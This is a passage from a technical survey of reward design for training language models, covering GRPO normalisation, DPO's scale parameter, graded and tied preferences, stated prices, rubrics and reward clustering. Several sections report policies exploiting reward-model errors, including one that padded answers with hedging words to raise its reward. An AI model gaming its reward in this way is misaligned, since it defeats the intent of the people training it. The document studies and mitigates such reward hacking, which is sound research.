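However, normalisation discards information about how much a response matters. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives an example from training a language model to recommend items, where the reward is the share of people who named the recommended item. Suppose one of eight responses names an item that only one person out of 40 chose, and the other seven score zero. Its advantage is 2.65, the same as if all 40 people had named the item. One model trained this way became unstable, and its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47, but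 another trained normally once the researchers controlled its output length.

The same thing can happen with a reward model's errors. If eight strong responses are equally good and their scores differ only by small errors, dividing by the scores' tiny standard deviation turns those errors into full-sized advantages. Without this division, compression would have kept their influence small.

Normalisation also changes the policy that training produces. Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO, with its usual penalty, multiplies the starting model's probabilities by an increasing function of the advantage that differs from the one in the exponential formula. Recovering the exponential formula requires both dropping the division by the standard deviation and correcting how GRPO calculates its penalty. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies rewards with a diversity bonus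 and reports that dividing by the standard deviation moved the balance between two answers by up to 0.19. The effect varied with group size but didn't consistently grow or shrink as groups got larger.

In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) discard the spacing between rewards and keep only the order. The best response in each group gets an advantage of 2, the worst gets −2, and the rest are evenly spaced between them. They argue that reward models are better at ranking responses than at measuring the differences between them. In tests on summarising and conversation with three sizes of language model, the method reached GRPO's final reward on held-out prompts earlier in training than GRPO did.

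Some of this speed may come from taking larger steps. With evenly spaced advantages from −2 to 2 and a group of eight, the average squared advantage is 1.7 times GRPO's, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the policy drifts from its starting point faster as a result. Even spacing also assumes that responses in neighbouring ranks always differ by the same amount, so the advantages of two nearly identical neighbours are as far apart as those of two very different ones.

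### When the order itself is wrong at the top

A reward model can also rank strong responses in the wrong order. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examine how much this matters under KL-penalised training in *Chasing the Tail*. Their Theorem 1 treats the reward model's score as a function f of the true reward. It assumes that, for every prompt, the true rewards of the starting model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a response's true reward is its percentile. It also assumes that the reward model's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the reward model can reorder the responses but can't change the overall distribution of scores.

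The first result is that the KL divergence of the trained policy depends only on β. This follows because the divergence depends on the distribution of the scores and not on which response has which score. All reward models that meet the assumptions can then be compared at the same amount of drift. The second result is a formula for the policy's average true reward:

∫ f⁻¹(u) × e^(u/β) du / (β × (e^(1/β) − 1))

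where the integral runs from 0 to 1. Here f⁻¹(u) is the true reward of the response that the reward model scores at u. The formula is a weighted average of these true rewards, with weights that grow exponentially with the score. When β is 0.1, the top tenth of scores carries 63% of the weight and the bottom tenth carries less than 0.01%.

The next table shows the average true percentile of the trained policy's responses, calculated with the formula, for a reward model that gets everything right, one that reverses the order of the worse half of responses, and one that reverses the order of the better half.

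| β | Correct order | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66 | 63 | 60 |
| 0.2 | 81 | 79 | 63 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 90 | 60 |
| 0.02 | 98 | 98 | 52 |

As β falls, the policy soon hardly ever produces the worse responses, so mistakes among them stop mattering, while mistakes among the better responses matter more and more. In the last column, quality rises and then falls as the policy moves further from its starting point, the usual pattern of over-optimisation.

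The damage depends on how much of the top of the ranking is wrong. If the reward model reverses the order only within the best tenth of responses, the policy's average true quality can't fall below the 90th percentile at very small β, because the policy still chooses from the true best tenth. Real failures can be worse, as when a reward model gives its highest score to a response that belongs near the bottom.

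The theorem doesn't apply to compression, because the second assumption rules it out. Compression keeps the responses in the right order, so it is an increasing function of the reward, and the only increasing function that keeps an even spread between 0 and 1 unchanged is f(u) = u.

A separate calculation suggests that compression does very little harm on a single prompt. Suppose the reward is log u, where u is a response's true percentile as a fraction, and β is 1/9. Training then weights each response by u⁹, which produces the same distribution as choosing the best of ten samples. The policy's responses average the 90.9th percentile. A policy trained on the uncompressed percentile, with β adjusted so that it moves equally far from the reference policy, averages less than 0.1 percentage points higher. Most of the damage from compression must therefore come from using a single β for prompts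 whose rewards are compressed to different degrees, or from the trade-offs between prompts.

A wrong order is more serious, because if the reward model systematically prefers the worse of two strong responses, more training against it makes the policy worse. Because of this danger, the paper tests detailed scoring rubrics as a replacement for a single learned score.

### The case for compressing the reward

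Compression can also be desirable. Bai and colleagues trained on the raw preference score, but wrote that there was "no good reason" for doing so except that earlier work had. They suspected that penalising bad behaviour more strongly would improve a model's worst responses, but didn't test it.

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest argument for changing the reward. Its objection is that Bradley–Terry rewards never show diminishing returns. Suppose one response beats a good reference answer 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. A reader would hardly notice the difference, yet the gap in reward is 2.3, so with β = 1 training multiplies the odds of the second response relative to the first by 10. The reward model may also be unable to rank the two reliably.

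To fix this, Wang and colleagues start from a goal. They call a response good if a rater would prefer it to the reference answer, and they want the policy to sample from the starting model's good responses. By Bayes' rule, the policy should then weight each response by its probability of being good. Under the exponential formula with β = 1, this happens if the reward is the logarithm of that probability:

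new reward = log σ(r − r_ref)

Here σ is the logistic curve from the Bradley–Terry model and r_ref is the reference answer's reward. The reference defines "good", and subtracting r_ref also removes the arbitrary constant that raw rewards contain for each prompt. Without the subtraction, a curved transformation would turn that constant into a real difference.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) proposes a similar transformation without the logarithm, so the reward is the probability of beating a reference response, averaged over several references.

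| Chance of beating the reference | Raw reward gap | Log of the chance | Chance itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.2 | −2.30 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.0 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 2.2 | −0.11 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 4.6 | −0.01 | 0.99 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | −0.001 | 0.999 |

Both transformations shrink the reward differences among strong responses. The logarithm preserves large differences among weak responses, so training continues to work on the prompts where the policy does badly. Using the probability itself shrinks those differences too.

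Wang and colleagues also use the logarithm to combine goals. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw rewards add up to the same total. Adding the logarithms of the chances amounts to multiplying the chances, which gives 81% for the first response and 45% for the second. The balanced response therefore scores much higher, provided the two judgements are independent. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) applies a similar idea using thresholds, discounting rewards above a "helpful enough" level and adding to the penalty below a harmfulness level.

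In experiments on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, Wang and colleagues set the helpfulness reference at the 85th percentile of the starting model's responses. At every level of drift they tried, policies trained on the combined transformed rewards beat those trained on the combined raw rewards, as judged by a separate model. This is evidence for the transformation as a whole, but the gain could come from diminishing returns, from the way the goals combine, or from weaker incentives to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

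An experiment by Bai and colleagues gives good reason to worry about such mistakes at high scores. They split their comparison data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of them. The two reward models gave the policy similar scores early on. Later, the one used in training gave it higher scores than the other, which suggests that the policy had begun to exploit errors peculiar to that reward model.

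Compression limits the damage from these errors without correcting them. For the reward model that reverses the better half of responses, giving every response in that half the same reward raises the average true percentile from 52 to 74 at β = 0.02. But if the order was right to begin with, the same change lowers the average from 98 to 74. Flattening the top therefore protects against serious errors there, but loses much of the benefit of an accurate reward model.

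### Transformations that favour the top

For some goals, it is better to stretch the top of the reward scale instead. When a programmer can run a language model several times and keep whichever program works, the quality of the best attempt matters more than the average. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) works out what reward a developer should use to maximise the quality of the best of k attempts.

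For tasks where an answer is simply right or wrong, the solution is to multiply the reward on each prompt by

k × (1 − p)^(k − 1)

where p is the trained policy's chance of success on one attempt. With k = 4, the multiplier is 2.9 on a hard problem where p is 10%, and 0.004 on an easy one where p is 90%. Matrenok and colleagues prove that dividing β by the same number on each prompt has exactly the same effect. Training then concentrates on hard problems. In experiments on mathematics and programming, the method matched one that samples several answers for every update, at a fraction of the cost.

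When rewards vary continuously, the transformation also changes the spacing within each prompt. Its slope at any reward is k × F^(k − 1), where F is the share of the policy's responses that score no higher. With k = 4, a small difference in reward counts four times as much as before at the top of the policy's range, and half as much as before at the median. So the same method gives less weight to prompts on which the policy already does well and magnifies differences between its best responses to each prompt.

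*InfAlign* (2024) handles this in two steps. It first replaces each reward with its percentile among the starting model's responses, then applies a curve suited to the way people will use the model. The first step removes any compression caused by judgement noise, since an increasing transformation doesn't alter percentiles. But it also puts two responses far apart if the starting model writes many responses of quality between theirs, even if a reader would find the two almost equally good.

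These proposals all choose the spacing of rewards for a stated purpose. Compression from judgement noise depends instead on how consistently raters judged each kind of response, so it suits the developer's purpose only by chance. A developer who wants diminishing returns would do better to specify them than to rely on noise. Applying a log-sigmoid to rewards that noise has already compressed may also make returns diminish more strongly than intended.

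### The scale parameter in direct preference optimisation

The same question of scale arises in DPO, through a parameter also called β. DPO turns the exponential formula around. If a policy is optimal for some reward, then that reward must equal the penalty strength times log(π/π₀), plus a constant for each prompt. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry model gives

P(A beats B) = σ(β × Δ)

where Δ measures how much training has raised log(π(A)/π(B)) above its starting value.

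Practitioners usually think of β as setting how far the policy may drift. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, shows that it is really a ratio:

β = λ / s

Here λ is the strength of the KL penalty and s is the scale of the raters' noise. A strong penalty with noisy raters can give the same β as a weak penalty with consistent raters, and the comparisons can't distinguish the two cases unless one fixes the unit of reward.

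β also affects how fast the policy learns. At the start of training, the gradient on Δ from each comparison has size β/2. A smaller β should allow more drift in the long run, since Δ has to be larger to fit the same win rate, but it also weakens each update. Kruzhilov found that, with a fixed learning rate, the policy drifted most at an intermediate β. The KL divergence per token was 0.83 with β = 0.002 and 0.54 with β = 0.01, while much smaller values of β left the policy close to where it began. The experiments used plain gradient descent, and optimisers that adapt the step size partly hide the effect.

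The loss can also be misleading, because it depends only on the product of β and Δ. Two runs with different settings had nearly identical losses on held-out data, but one had drifted about three times as far as the other, and their win rates on a standard test differed by about 14 percentage points.

Kruzhilov proposes dividing the DPO loss by β and subtracting a constant. The best policy stays the same, but β no longer changes the size of the first updates, so the developer can set the preference scale and the learning rate separately. Kruzhilov doesn't claim that this produces better policies than carefully tuned ordinary DPO, and found no significant difference between them over eight pairs of runs.

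DPO with a single β compresses strong responses just as a reward model does. In the example with 25% noise, fitting the win rates with β = 0.1 requires a Δ of 33 for the weak pair and 5 for the strong pair, although the quality difference is 10 in both. A developer who knew the noise could correct this by using a β about six times smaller for the strong pair. In ordinary DPO, that would also make the first updates from the strong pair six times weaker. Dividing each pair's loss by its own β would undo this weakening, but the strong pairs would then carry more weight wherever the network cannot fit both kinds of pair.

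## Collecting strength of preference and handling near ties

A reward model can fail on strong responses because it misestimates how much better one is than another, or because it learned from raters who often couldn't tell which was better. Asking raters how much better a response is can recover the size of the difference, but it does little when they can't tell which is better. A rater who overlooks an error in a proof will also overlook it when using a seven-point scale.

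### Grades of preference

The easiest extra information to collect is how much better one response is than the other. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had three to five people compare each pair of responses and call one "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other. They left out an "equal" option so that annotators would look harder for small differences. They then averaged the three most similar labels for each pair and rounded the result. The result was zero for 22% of pairs, which they dropped from training. Since annotators couldn't report a tie, a zero meant that they had disagreed about which response was better.

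Annotators agreed only moderately, with the raw labels scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Filtering raised agreement to 0.88, but much of that rise is automatic, because the filter kept the labels that agreed most.

There are two common ways to put a grade m (1, 2 or 3) into the Bradley–Terry loss:

margin loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

scaled loss = −m × log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

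The first came from Meta's Llama 2 project and the second from Wang and colleagues. They affect the reward differently. The table shows the reward gap that minimises each loss when raters choose A over B 75% of the time and give the same grade whichever response they choose.

| Grade on every label | Ordinary loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
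| Better | 1.1 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Much better | 1.1 | 3.7 | 1.1 |

Only the margin loss changes the spacing here, and the new spacing comes largely from the numbers the developer assigned to the grades. The scaled loss weights an error on a "much better" pair three times as heavily as one on a "slightly better" pair, so it changes which pairs the network gets right when it can't fit them all.

Wang and colleagues compared the losses on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses. With the same starting language model, the ordinary and margin losses both reached 91.5%, and the scaled loss reached 92.7%. In the category they describe as comparing good responses with great ones, the ordinary loss reached 80.3%, the margin loss 78.5% and the scaled loss 83.5%. So the scaled loss may help reward models tell great responses from good ones, but RewardBench checks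 only the order of responses and can't show whether the margin or scaled loss improved the spacing between their rewards.

The grades provide little information about good responses. The same annotators had also rated each response's helpfulness on a five-point scale, and in 93% of the strong preferences the two ratings differed by 3 or 4 points, which is possible only if the worse response scored 1 or 2. "Much better" therefore nearly always means that one response was poor, and both losses put extra emphasis on those pairs.

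Comparisons picked up differences that ratings missed. Among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still leaned towards one response 45.5% of the time. A developer who wants to distinguish between two responses rated 5 should therefore ask for a direct comparison.

### Learning where each grade begins

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that nobody has a principled way to choose the margins. They learn the boundaries between grades from the data instead. Raters give the same kind of label as before, and the model assumes that each grade covers a range of reward gaps, with random noise added to the gap. For example, suppose a gap between −0.5 and 0.5 means a tie, and one beyond 2 in either direction means "much better". If A's true lead is 1, the model predicts these labels:

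| Label | Share of raters |
|---|---|
| A much better | 27% |
| A slightly better | 35% |
| Tie | 20% |
| B slightly better | 14% |
| B much better | 5% |

Training adjusts the rewards and the boundaries together to make the observed labels as likely as possible. On unseen pairs, the predicted grade was within one step of the rater's about 85% of the time. One step is a generous allowance. In the HelpSteer2-Preference data, for example, always guessing "equal" would be within one step of the averaged label 55% of the time.

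This method can recover spacing if raters use the grades consistently, but it assumes the same noise for every pair. Graded labels could also test that assumption. Suppose judgement noise is 25% of quality, as in the earlier example, and raters say "much better" whenever the perceived difference exceeds 20. A response of quality 17 then beats one of quality 15 about as often as 90 beats 80, so win rates barely distinguish the two pairs. But raters would say "much better" in 53% of their judgements of the 90–80 pair, often in favour of the worse response, and in fewer than 0.1% of their judgements of the 17–15 pair. A model with a single set of grade boundaries and equal noise for every pair could not fit both results.

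The test works only if "much better" means the same difference in quality everywhere. Raters might instead say it when they feel sure, in which case the two pairs would look alike again. Khorasani and colleagues built a version of DPO for each possibility. One requires the same reward gap for a given grade on every prompt, and the other requires a larger gap on prompts where judgements are noisier. They also prove that grades can reveal a prompt's noise scale only if the margins are inconsistent with a single score per response. If A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1 and A beats C by 2, scores of 2, 1 and 0 explain all three margins, and the noise scale remains unknown. If A beats C by 3, no scores do, and the mismatch fixes the scale. (The proof takes the model's noise-adjusted score gaps as known, which real labels don't provide.)

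Their best method combines the first version with a correction for length. A reward model scored its responses above those of ordinary DPO in 65% of comparisons on 800 prompts. This large improvement comes from the margins, the noise scales and the length correction together.

*ResponseRank* (2025), another recent test, found a smaller benefit from using preference strength. It uses strength only to rank comparisons, so it needs no numerical margins. With raters' own labels of "slight" or "clear" preference, accuracy on RewardBench rose by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). In theory, response times could help to distinguish the equal-noise account from the proportional one, but they did poorly as a measure of strength, perhaps because reading speed and text length hide the effect of how close the responses are.

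### When raters can report a tie

An "equal" option gives raters a way to report that they see no difference. Statisticians have had models for this since the 1960s. As *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) recounts, Glenn and David added a threshold to Thurstone's model in 1960, so that a rater declares a tie when the perceived difference is too small. Rao and Kupper did the same for the Bradley–Terry model in 1967. In their version, A wins with probability

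P(A wins) = v_A / (v_A + ν × v_B)

where v is a response's strength and ν sets the width of the tie band. If ν is 2, two equal responses produce a win for each side and a tie one-third of the time each. If A is three times as strong as B, A wins 60% of the time, B wins 14%, and the rest are ties.

Like Rao and Kupper's model, Davidson's 1970 model makes ties more likely as A and B get closer in strength, but it keeps the odds of A winning rather than B equal to the ratio of their strengths, v_A/v_B. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) builds both models into DPO, so that training on a pair labelled "tie" pulls the two responses' implicit rewards together. With ordinary DPO, developers would have to discard the pair or pick a winner arbitrarily.

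Discarding ties can distort the spacing between rewards. In the example, the true reward gap is log 3, or 1.1. With the ties removed, A wins 4.2 times as often as B, and the fitted gap rises to 1.4. If the tie band were wider, with ν at 4, nearly half the comparisons would be ties and the fitted gap would rise to 1.7. Dropping ties could therefore exaggerate differences most where raters find responses hardest to separate. Under Davidson's model, dropping ties doesn't distort the gap, because the odds of A beating B in the remaining comparisons are still correct.

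*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes how some chatbot rankings count a tie as half a win for each side. In the Rao–Kupper example, this gives a gap of 1.0, which is slightly too small but closer to the true gap than the estimate from discarding the ties. There has been little human data for choosing between the models. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) lists the lack of human-labelled datasets with ties as a limitation of its experiments.

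Ties can stop a reward model from learning a difference that raters don't see. They can't help raters see one that they have missed.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Grades still don't show whether "much better" on a haiku matters as much as "much better" on a medical question. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that labels recording only which response is better can't settle such trade-offs. Imagine two language models, each giving the better response to a different one of two prompts, and two developers who disagree about which prompt matters more. Both developers would label every pair identically, so however many labels they collected, any training algorithm would have to choose the same model for both, and one developer would get the wrong model.

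The proof assumes that a labeller always gives the same answer to the same comparison. When answers vary, win rates give some information about strength of preference, but only if the noise behaves as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Whitfill and Slocum doubt that it does, because a response that corrects an obvious spelling mistake and one that corrects dangerous health advice would both win nearly every comparison, although the second correction matters much more.

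Their remedy is to have labellers put the better response on top and type the most they would be happy to spend to get it instead of the worse one. Five labellers did this for over 25,000 pairs, taking 6–10% longer per pair than they would have for a plain choice. Some labels in the dataset express each improvement's value relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in money.

If w is the stated value of A over B, the loss for a pair is

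(r_A − r_B − w)²

This loss fits the average stated value, so judgement noise affects it less than it affects a loss fitted to win rates. In the example with 25% noise, the fitted Bradley–Terry gap is 3.3 for the pair 10 and 20, but only 0.5 for the pair 80 and 90. If raters reported the differences they perceived, counting a preference for the worse response as negative, the average would be 10 for both pairs. Noise would no longer compress the top of the scale, although the pair 80 and 90 would need about 29 times as many labels as the pair 10 and 20 for an equally precise average.

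Whitfill and Slocum report three kinds of evidence that the prices carry information. First, they trained one model on the prices and another with ordinary DPO, then compared each model's implicit reward gaps with prices it had not seen. The squared error was 56% lower for the model trained on prices. Random numbers couldn't be predicted, so the prices are more than noise. But this result doesn't show that they measure quality correctly, because only one of the two models was trained to predict them.

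Second, they take the distribution of prices across pairs as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, because it was more peaked than a logistic curve and had thinner tails. This argument is weak because the model assumes a logistic curve for the noise in repeated judgements of one pair. It does not predict how quality gaps vary between pairs, which depends on who wrote the responses and how the developer paired them.

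In the most relevant experiment, labellers also chose between two whole models, a judgement that wasn't itself a price. The models differed on only three prompts, so a labeller could consider all the differences together. Training on prices favoured the model the labeller preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%. However, Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several set-ups and expanded the one that looked promising, which may have inflated the result.

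Full training gave smaller gains. On unseen pairs, DPO ranked the preferred response higher 51.1% of the time, and training on prices did so 51.6% of the time. Weighting each pair by its price raised these figures to 52.8% and 56.7%. DPO did better on differences of style, at 66.7% against 55.6%. These results are consistent with prices shifting training towards mistakes on high-priced pairs without making the model better at telling responses apart.

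### Whether stated prices can be trusted

Nobody in the study paid anything, but Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research for the view that real and hypothetical payments don't differ greatly. Uniform exaggeration would do no harm, because they propose dividing each labeller's answers by the standard deviation of those answers, which would remove a factor of two if a labeller doubled every value. Uneven exaggeration is more worrying. For example, a labeller might overstate the value of correcting medical advice because a large sum seems the responsible answer, but answer honestly about improving a poem. The only way to check is to make some of the choices real, for example by letting labellers spend part of a bonus on better answers to their own questions.

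Dividing by the standard deviation also has a drawback, because it assumes that every labeller has seen equally important improvements on average. If someone mostly labelled medical questions, it would shrink their large differences to match another labeller's small ones.

Another objection is that prices may be compressed, as ratings and magnitude estimates may be. Labellers may spread their answers over a comfortable range of numbers, as Stevens' observers seem to have done, so that an improvement 100 times as valuable gets a price only ten times as high. Diminishing returns to money matter much less, because the sums are so small. For someone with $10,000 whose value for money follows Bernoulli's logarithm, losing $10 is 10.005 times as bad as losing $1.

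The experiment with whole models can't rule this out. In the earlier choice between saving one user 30 minutes and saving two users 5 minutes each, prices that grew as the square root of the benefit would be 5.5 for the first option and 4.5 in total for the second. The first option would still have the higher price, so the experiment could miss moderate compression.

A better test would use three responses, A, B and C, to the same prompt. The price of A over B plus the price of B over C should equal the price of A over C. If each step is really worth 10 and stated prices follow the square root of the true value, the prices of the two steps will add up to 6.3, but the price of A over C will be only 4.5. The squared-error loss already assumes that prices are additive, so failing the test would show that no set of rewards can fit them. Passing would be good evidence that stated prices are proportional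 to some underlying quantity, though perhaps not the one the developer cares about.

### How much numerical feedback is enough

Prices may be worth collecting even if a developer can afford only a few. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, ask how much a developer can lose by using comparisons alone. They describe training as choosing which of a language model's existing strategies to use for each prompt. The model can't identify the ideal strategy for every prompt, so it must sometimes use one strategy for many prompts.

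Suppose a model must use either a quick strategy or a careful one on all three prompts. The quick answers are worth 10, 10 and 0, and the careful ones are worth 9 each. The quick strategy wins two of the three comparisons, but the careful one is worth more in total, 27 to 20. Zhao and colleagues think this may happen with reasoning. For 50 questions, they paired two correct answers, one that backtracked to check its steps and one that didn't, and a language model rater usually preferred the direct one. Backtracking looks like wasted effort when both answers are right, but it helps on other problems.

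For any training algorithm that uses only comparisons, there are provably goals for which the trained model is worse than the best achievable model by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even with perfect, unlimited comparisons. It is a worst-case result, so the gap may be far smaller for ordinary goals.

A second theorem concerns noisy choices whose odds equal the ratio of the two responses' values. This is the Bradley–Terry model with value corresponding to v rather than r. In this case, the loss can grow in direct proportion to the number of strategies. Multiplying the value of every response to a prompt by 100 leaves the ratios unchanged, so choices can't reveal that the prompt matters 100 times as much. If value corresponds to r, the noise does carry enough information, but pairwise choices can't determine whether value corresponds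 to v or r.

A little numerical feedback removes most of this worst-case loss. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory that the number of numerical judgements needed to keep the loss within a fixed factor grows only as the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. Going from 100 strategies to 10,000 would raise the lower bound on the loss tenfold with comparisons alone, but would only quadruple the number of judgements needed. Annotators could give these judgements by flagging especially bad responses or by rating the strength of some preferences.

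The theorem compares numerical judgements with an ideal dataset containing every comparison on every prompt, and it assumes that the numbers are correct, so it doesn't give a budget for a real project. Still, it suggests a sensible approach in which raters compare most pairs and give numerical judgements on a smaller number, chosen to link different prompts and quality levels.

### Finer distinctions among strong responses

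Better spacing between scores doesn't help if the labels are wrong about which response is better. A rubric can help by directing attention to specific differences. Zhang and colleagues proved a theorem that shows why errors among the best responses matter most when the KL penalty is weak, and they built rubrics that target those responses.

Their method needs no human ratings. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, writes yes-or-no criteria for each prompt and weights them from 1 to 3. It then compares two strong responses and adds or revises criteria to distinguish them. The longer version repeats this step, each time using the two responses in a pool that score highest on the current rubric. For one medical prompt, two strong answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion about urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer met. During policy training, a smaller model checks each criterion,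 and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets, so the method doesn't use a Bradley–Terry loss.

Zhang and colleagues tested how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's own choice between two responses.

| Rubric | Pairs of stronger responses | Pairs of weaker responses |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Refined on one good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% |
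| Refined on one great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Refined on four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Refined on four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Refining on great pairs helped most where it was meant to. The test counted every tie as a mistake, so accuracy below 50% doesn't mean the rubrics did worse than chance. Some of the gain may also come just from having fewer ties. If refinement had broken ties in 18% of the pairs by picking winners at random, accuracy would still have risen by 9 points. Ties are common with rubrics, as the lawyers' scores in JudgmentBench showed, so reporting the number of ties alongside accuracy would make the result easier to interpret.

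The training results are more convincing. On health questions, a policy trained with the initial rubrics beat a reference model 21.7% of the time, and one trained with rubrics refined on four great and diverse pairs beat it 34.4% of the time. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged these comparisons, but scores on HealthBench, which uses expert-curated criteria, also rose from 0.30 to 0.35. The refined rubrics seem to capture something real about medical answers, though nobody has shown that people would agree with the rubric scores on which of two strong answers is better.

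Another way to focus on the top of the quality range is to train on pairs of better responses. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model score responses from 0 to 9 and trained policies with DPO on different selections of pairs. Policies trained on pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 did 9.35 points better on average across six benchmarks than those trained on pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less. Score gaps within pairs were similar in the two selections, so larger gaps can't explain the result.

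This supports including high-scoring pairs, but it doesn't test discrimination alone. DPO favours the chosen responses over the rejected ones, so a policy trained on high-scoring pairs also learns from better examples. The gain was also smaller when He and colleagues had already improved the scoring method and selected pairs with moderate gaps. Requiring high scores then raised the average by only 1.4 points.

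He and colleagues also found that training on pairs whose scores differed by 2 or 3 gave results 1.3 points better than training on pairs that differed by 1, and 5.4 points better than training on pairs that differed by 4 or more. The scaled loss instead gives the most weight to the largest differences. The studies aren't directly comparable, since Wang and colleagues trained reward models on human grades and He and colleagues trained policies on a model's scores. But even if a pair with a large difference is important to get right, the network may learn little from it because it already gets such pairs right.

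### Treating small reward differences as ties

Sometimes small differences should be ignored. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", for which six players who won a title that year are equally good answers. The reward model Skywork V1 gave Novak Djokovic a score of −1.3 but Robert Farah, a men's doubles champion, −19.3. Jack Sock, who didn't win, scored −18.8, slightly higher than Farah.

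Ordinary accuracy tests don't measure most of this because they treat one response in every pair as better. Viswanathan and colleagues distinguish two properties. Let u be a response's true value, r its reward, and ε a tolerance below which a reward gap counts as a tie.

- **Discriminative ability** is the probability that r(A) exceeds r(B) by more than ε when u(A) is greater than u(B).
- **Specificity** is the probability that r(A) and r(B) differ by no more than ε when u(A) equals u(B).

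A reward model can order unequal responses perfectly and still be poor at recognising ties. Suppose true value comes in whole steps, and the reward adds an error of up to half a step in either direction. Every better response then scores higher, but two equally good responses almost never get the same score. Treating scores within some tolerance as tied removes some of these false differences, but a larger tolerance also turns some real differences into ties. Viswanathan and colleagues show that when unequal responses differ by one step, the average of the model's accuracy on ordering and on ties can't exceed 5/6 at any tolerance. Rounding each reward to the nearest step would make both perfect.

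Nobody knows where the steps are, so their method estimates them from the reward model's uncertainty. It requires no extra work from raters and leaves the reward model's own training unchanged. The method scores each response four times while randomly switching off 2% of the network's units, and uses the spread of the scores to measure uncertainty. It then calculates the probability that two responses' rewards differ by less than a chosen amount Δ. Responses go into the same cluster only if this probability is high enough for every pair in it. The clusters are numbered with consecutive whole numbers from lowest to highest, and each response's new reward is its cluster's number.

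On a benchmark of prompts with several correct answers, clustering raised the average of the two properties for all four reward models tested. The loss that came with this gain varied a good deal.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability, before and after | Specificity, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% → 97.4% | 42.4% → 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% → 96.0% | 45.2% → 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% → 82.6% | 41.4% → 78.5% |
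| ArmoRM | 93.3% → 85.4% | 35.4% → 56.0% |

Viswanathan and colleagues also tested whether clustering prevents a policy from exploiting small false differences in reward. They trained a reward model on data in which 80% of the pairs rewarded following instructions and 20% rewarded hedging words such as "possibly". A policy trained on the raw reward first learned the task, then filled its answers with hedges and got worse at following instructions. A policy trained on the clustered reward hedged less and kept its performance.

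They then trained policies with GRPO on ordinary prompts, using the same four reward models. Of 24 comparisons on mathematics and instruction-following tests, clustering improved the result by more than one standard deviation in 10 and made no clear difference in the other 14. In one of those 14, with Skywork V2 and a strong KL penalty, the average on a mathematics test fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because one of the three runs collapsed. The runs varied too much for this to count as a significant loss. Viswanathan and colleagues say the same failure affects training on raw rewards.

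Clustering is especially useful with GRPO, which magnifies tiny errors in the rewards of equally good responses. If all the responses fall into one cluster, their rewards are equal and the errors have no effect.

However, clustering removes some of the spacing between rewards and restores none, because neighbouring clusters differ by 1 whether their original rewards were close together or far apart. A fixed Δ also treats strong responses differently from weak ones if the reward compresses the top of the range. With Δ at 2, the strong pair in the 25% noise example would probably fall into one cluster and the weak pair into two, although the difference in quality is the same. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes the same amount of error at every level of value.

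### When to refine and when to merge

Rubric refinement and clustering treat two strong responses with nearly equal rewards in opposite ways. Refinement searches for a difference that the reward missed, while clustering treats the small difference in reward as an error. Clustering the medical answers together would have hidden the missing instruction to order urgent imaging. But adding a criterion to separate Djokovic from Farah in the Wimbledon answers would have taught the policy a preference that no user has.

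Judging a sample of close pairs more carefully could show which case applies. If people with relevant knowledge and time to check mostly agree on a winner, the difference is real, and a better rubric or better-informed raters should help. If the same people change their minds when they see the pair again, and nothing about the task depends on the choice, the developer can safely treat the pair as a tie. If each person is consistent but people disagree with each other, the responses differ in a way that matters to users, and neither a sharper criterion nor a tie describes that difference well.

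Zhao and colleagues mention that merging can be built into the labels by telling raters to call a tie unless one response is significantly better. They add that this suits only tasks where a coarse idea of success is enough. It suits a factual question better than a long research report, where many small improvements can add up to a large one.

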